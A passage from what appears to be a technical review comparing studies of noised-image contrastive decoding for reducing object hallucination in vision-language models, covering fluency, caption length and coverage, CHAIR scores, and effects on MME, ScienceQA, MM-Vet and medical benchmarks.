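In *ClearSight*'s table, the score falls by about 17% with a noised image. (The paper's text gives the loss as 18%, 19% and 45% in different places.) In the later study, it falls by only 3%. *ClearSight* presents the formula without the plausibility cutoff. If its experiments also omitted the cutoff, that could explain the much larger loss, but the paper doesn't state whether they did.

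The later study by Yin and colleagues also tested sampling. The cutoff alone raised the NoCaps captioning score from 81.4 with plain sampling to 83.1, but adding noised-image subtraction lowered it to 80.9.

Leng and colleagues tested their method without the cutoff but measured MME scores rather than fluency. Removing the cutoff lowered LLaVA-1.5's perception total from 1,341 to 1,299 and its cognition total from 323 to 303. Both differences are about as large as the variation between runs, or smaller. MME's yes-or-no answers can't show whether longer text would become incoherent without the cutoff.

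Text can also stay fluent while becoming less accurate. In one *ClearSight* example, LLaVA-1.5-7B with noised-image subtraction wrote a well-formed description of apples, oranges, bananas and grapes for a picture of purple fruit cut open. A direct test of fluency would ask people to rate grammar and coherence separately from accuracy, but none of the image studies discussed here has done this for noised-image subtraction.

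### Length and detail of captions

Strong contrast can reduce hallucination by making captions shorter. Jo and colleagues show this most clearly for ACG, because they report caption length at many contrast strengths. These results are for LLaVA-1.5 with a 128-token limit. F1 here is calculated from the objects mentioned in captions, not from yes-or-no answers.

| Strength γ | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | F1 | Average length |
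|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 47.4% | 12.8% | 77.8% | 91.6 |
| 1.9 | 36.4% | 8.6% | 79.3% | 83.5 |
| 2.4 (default) | 21.0% | 4.8% | 74.4% | 72.4 |
| 2.8 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 60.4% | 42.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.2% | 4.2% | 51.8% | 25.8 |

If precision is roughly one minus CHAIR-I, these figures imply that the captions mentioned about 70% of the objects present at γ = 1.0 and 1.9, 61% at the default and 35% at γ = 3.0. Raising γ to 1.9 reduced hallucinations with little loss of coverage. Raising it beyond the default hardly improved CHAIR-I, while CHAIR-S kept falling as the captions became shorter. Jo and colleagues chose the default on the same benchmark they used to report results, so it may work less well elsewhere.

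Noised-image subtraction doesn't usually have this effect. In the same study, it slightly raised F1, from 70.6% to 72.5%. Similarly, coverage stayed about the same or rose on AMBER and in the tests by Anand and colleagues. The GPT-4V ratings from Leng and colleagues also showed more detail, though they covered very few images.

Liu's results are very different:

| Model and method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Objects present that were mentioned |
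|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, ordinary | 18.2% | 6.2% | 61.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, noised image | 12.2% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, HTDC | 11.6% | 4.7% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, ordinary | 21.6% | 7.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, noised image | 9.2% | 3.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, HTDC | 4.4% | 1.7% | 39.4% |

On LLaVA-1.5, noised-image subtraction cut the share of objects the model mentioned by more than half, and a larger proportion of the remaining mentions were wrong. No other study discussed here found such a sharp decline, so the cause is more likely a problem with the settings or code than a general property of the method. On the newer Qwen3-VL, coverage fell much less, and CHAIR-S fell by more than half. HTDC reduced hallucination further on that model, but the model also mentioned fewer objects.

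None of these three groups reports caption lengths for noised-image subtraction, so we can't tell how much of its effect on coverage, CIDEr or computing time comes from changes in caption length.

### General ability

Leng and colleagues also tested whether their method harms abilities unrelated to hallucination, using all 14 subtasks of MME. The ten perception subtasks, which include recognising celebrities, landmarks and printed text, are scored out of a total of 2,000. The four cognition subtasks, which cover common sense, arithmetic, translation and computer code, are scored out of a total of 800. With sampling, the method raised the perception score from 1,279 to 1,364 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 1,365 to 1,403 for Qwen-VL. LLaVA-1.5's cognition score stayed at 353.

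InstructBLIP improved most, with higher scores on nine of the ten perception subtasks and all four cognition subtasks. Its published perception total rose from 1,224 to 1,447. The subtask scores add up to less than those totals, but their sum also rose substantially, from 984 to 1,168.

In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin and colleagues found a similar gain in perception with sampling, but a loss with greedy decoding.

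| Decoding | Perception | Cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1,282.1 | 286.7 |
| Sampling, cutoff alone | 1,392.4 | 302.6 |
| Sampling, noised image | 1,361.7 | 278.6 |
| Sampling, SID | 1,364.6 | 284.1 |
| Greedy | 1,475.1 | 349.6 |
| Greedy, noised image | 1,389.9 | 294.6 |
| Greedy, SID | 1,396.4 | 304.1 |

Noised-image subtraction raised the perception score by 80 points over plain sampling, close to the 85 that Leng and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5. But the cutoff alone raised it by 110, and greedy decoding by 193, so the apparent improvement comes from using plain sampling as a weak baseline. With greedy decoding, the subtraction lowered the perception score by 85 points and the cognition score by 55.

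Leng and colleagues' results with stricter cutoffs fit this explanation. When they raised β from 0.1 to 0.5, LLaVA-1.5's perception score rose from 1,341 to 1,474, which is roughly what greedy decoding reaches without a second pass. At β = 0.5, the best setting they tested, the subtraction can change a yes-or-no answer only if the model's preferred answer has a probability of at most 67%.

Liu found smaller losses with greedy decoding. The perception score fell from 1,508 to 1,478 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 1,702 to 1,696 for Qwen3-VL-4B. The cognition score was unchanged for LLaVA-1.5 and fell from 631 to 608 for Qwen3-VL-4B. Yin and colleagues also found losses, but the size of the loss depends on the model and the implementation.

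Other tests of general ability also show losses. In *ClearSight*, noised-image subtraction lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, from 68.0% to 64.5%, and the 13B model's from 71.6% to 70.0%. Disturbed instructions lowered both scores more, to 62.4% and 69.2%. On MM-Vet, Liu reports that LLaVA-1.5 fell from 29.9 to 7.1 and Qwen3-VL stayed at 69.0. The LLaVA-1.5 result is probably another sign of a faulty setup, because an earlier comparison found a slight gain on MM-Vet for LLaVA-1.5-7B with a noised reference.

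Medical images are a demanding case because small details can determine the answer. *VGS-Decoding* (2026) tested noised-image subtraction with greedy decoding on three medical models and two sets of questions. Overall scores fell by 1.5 to 5.9 points in five of the six comparisons and rose by 0.5 points in the sixth. LLaVA-Med, a version of LLaVA adapted to biomedical images, had the largest drop.
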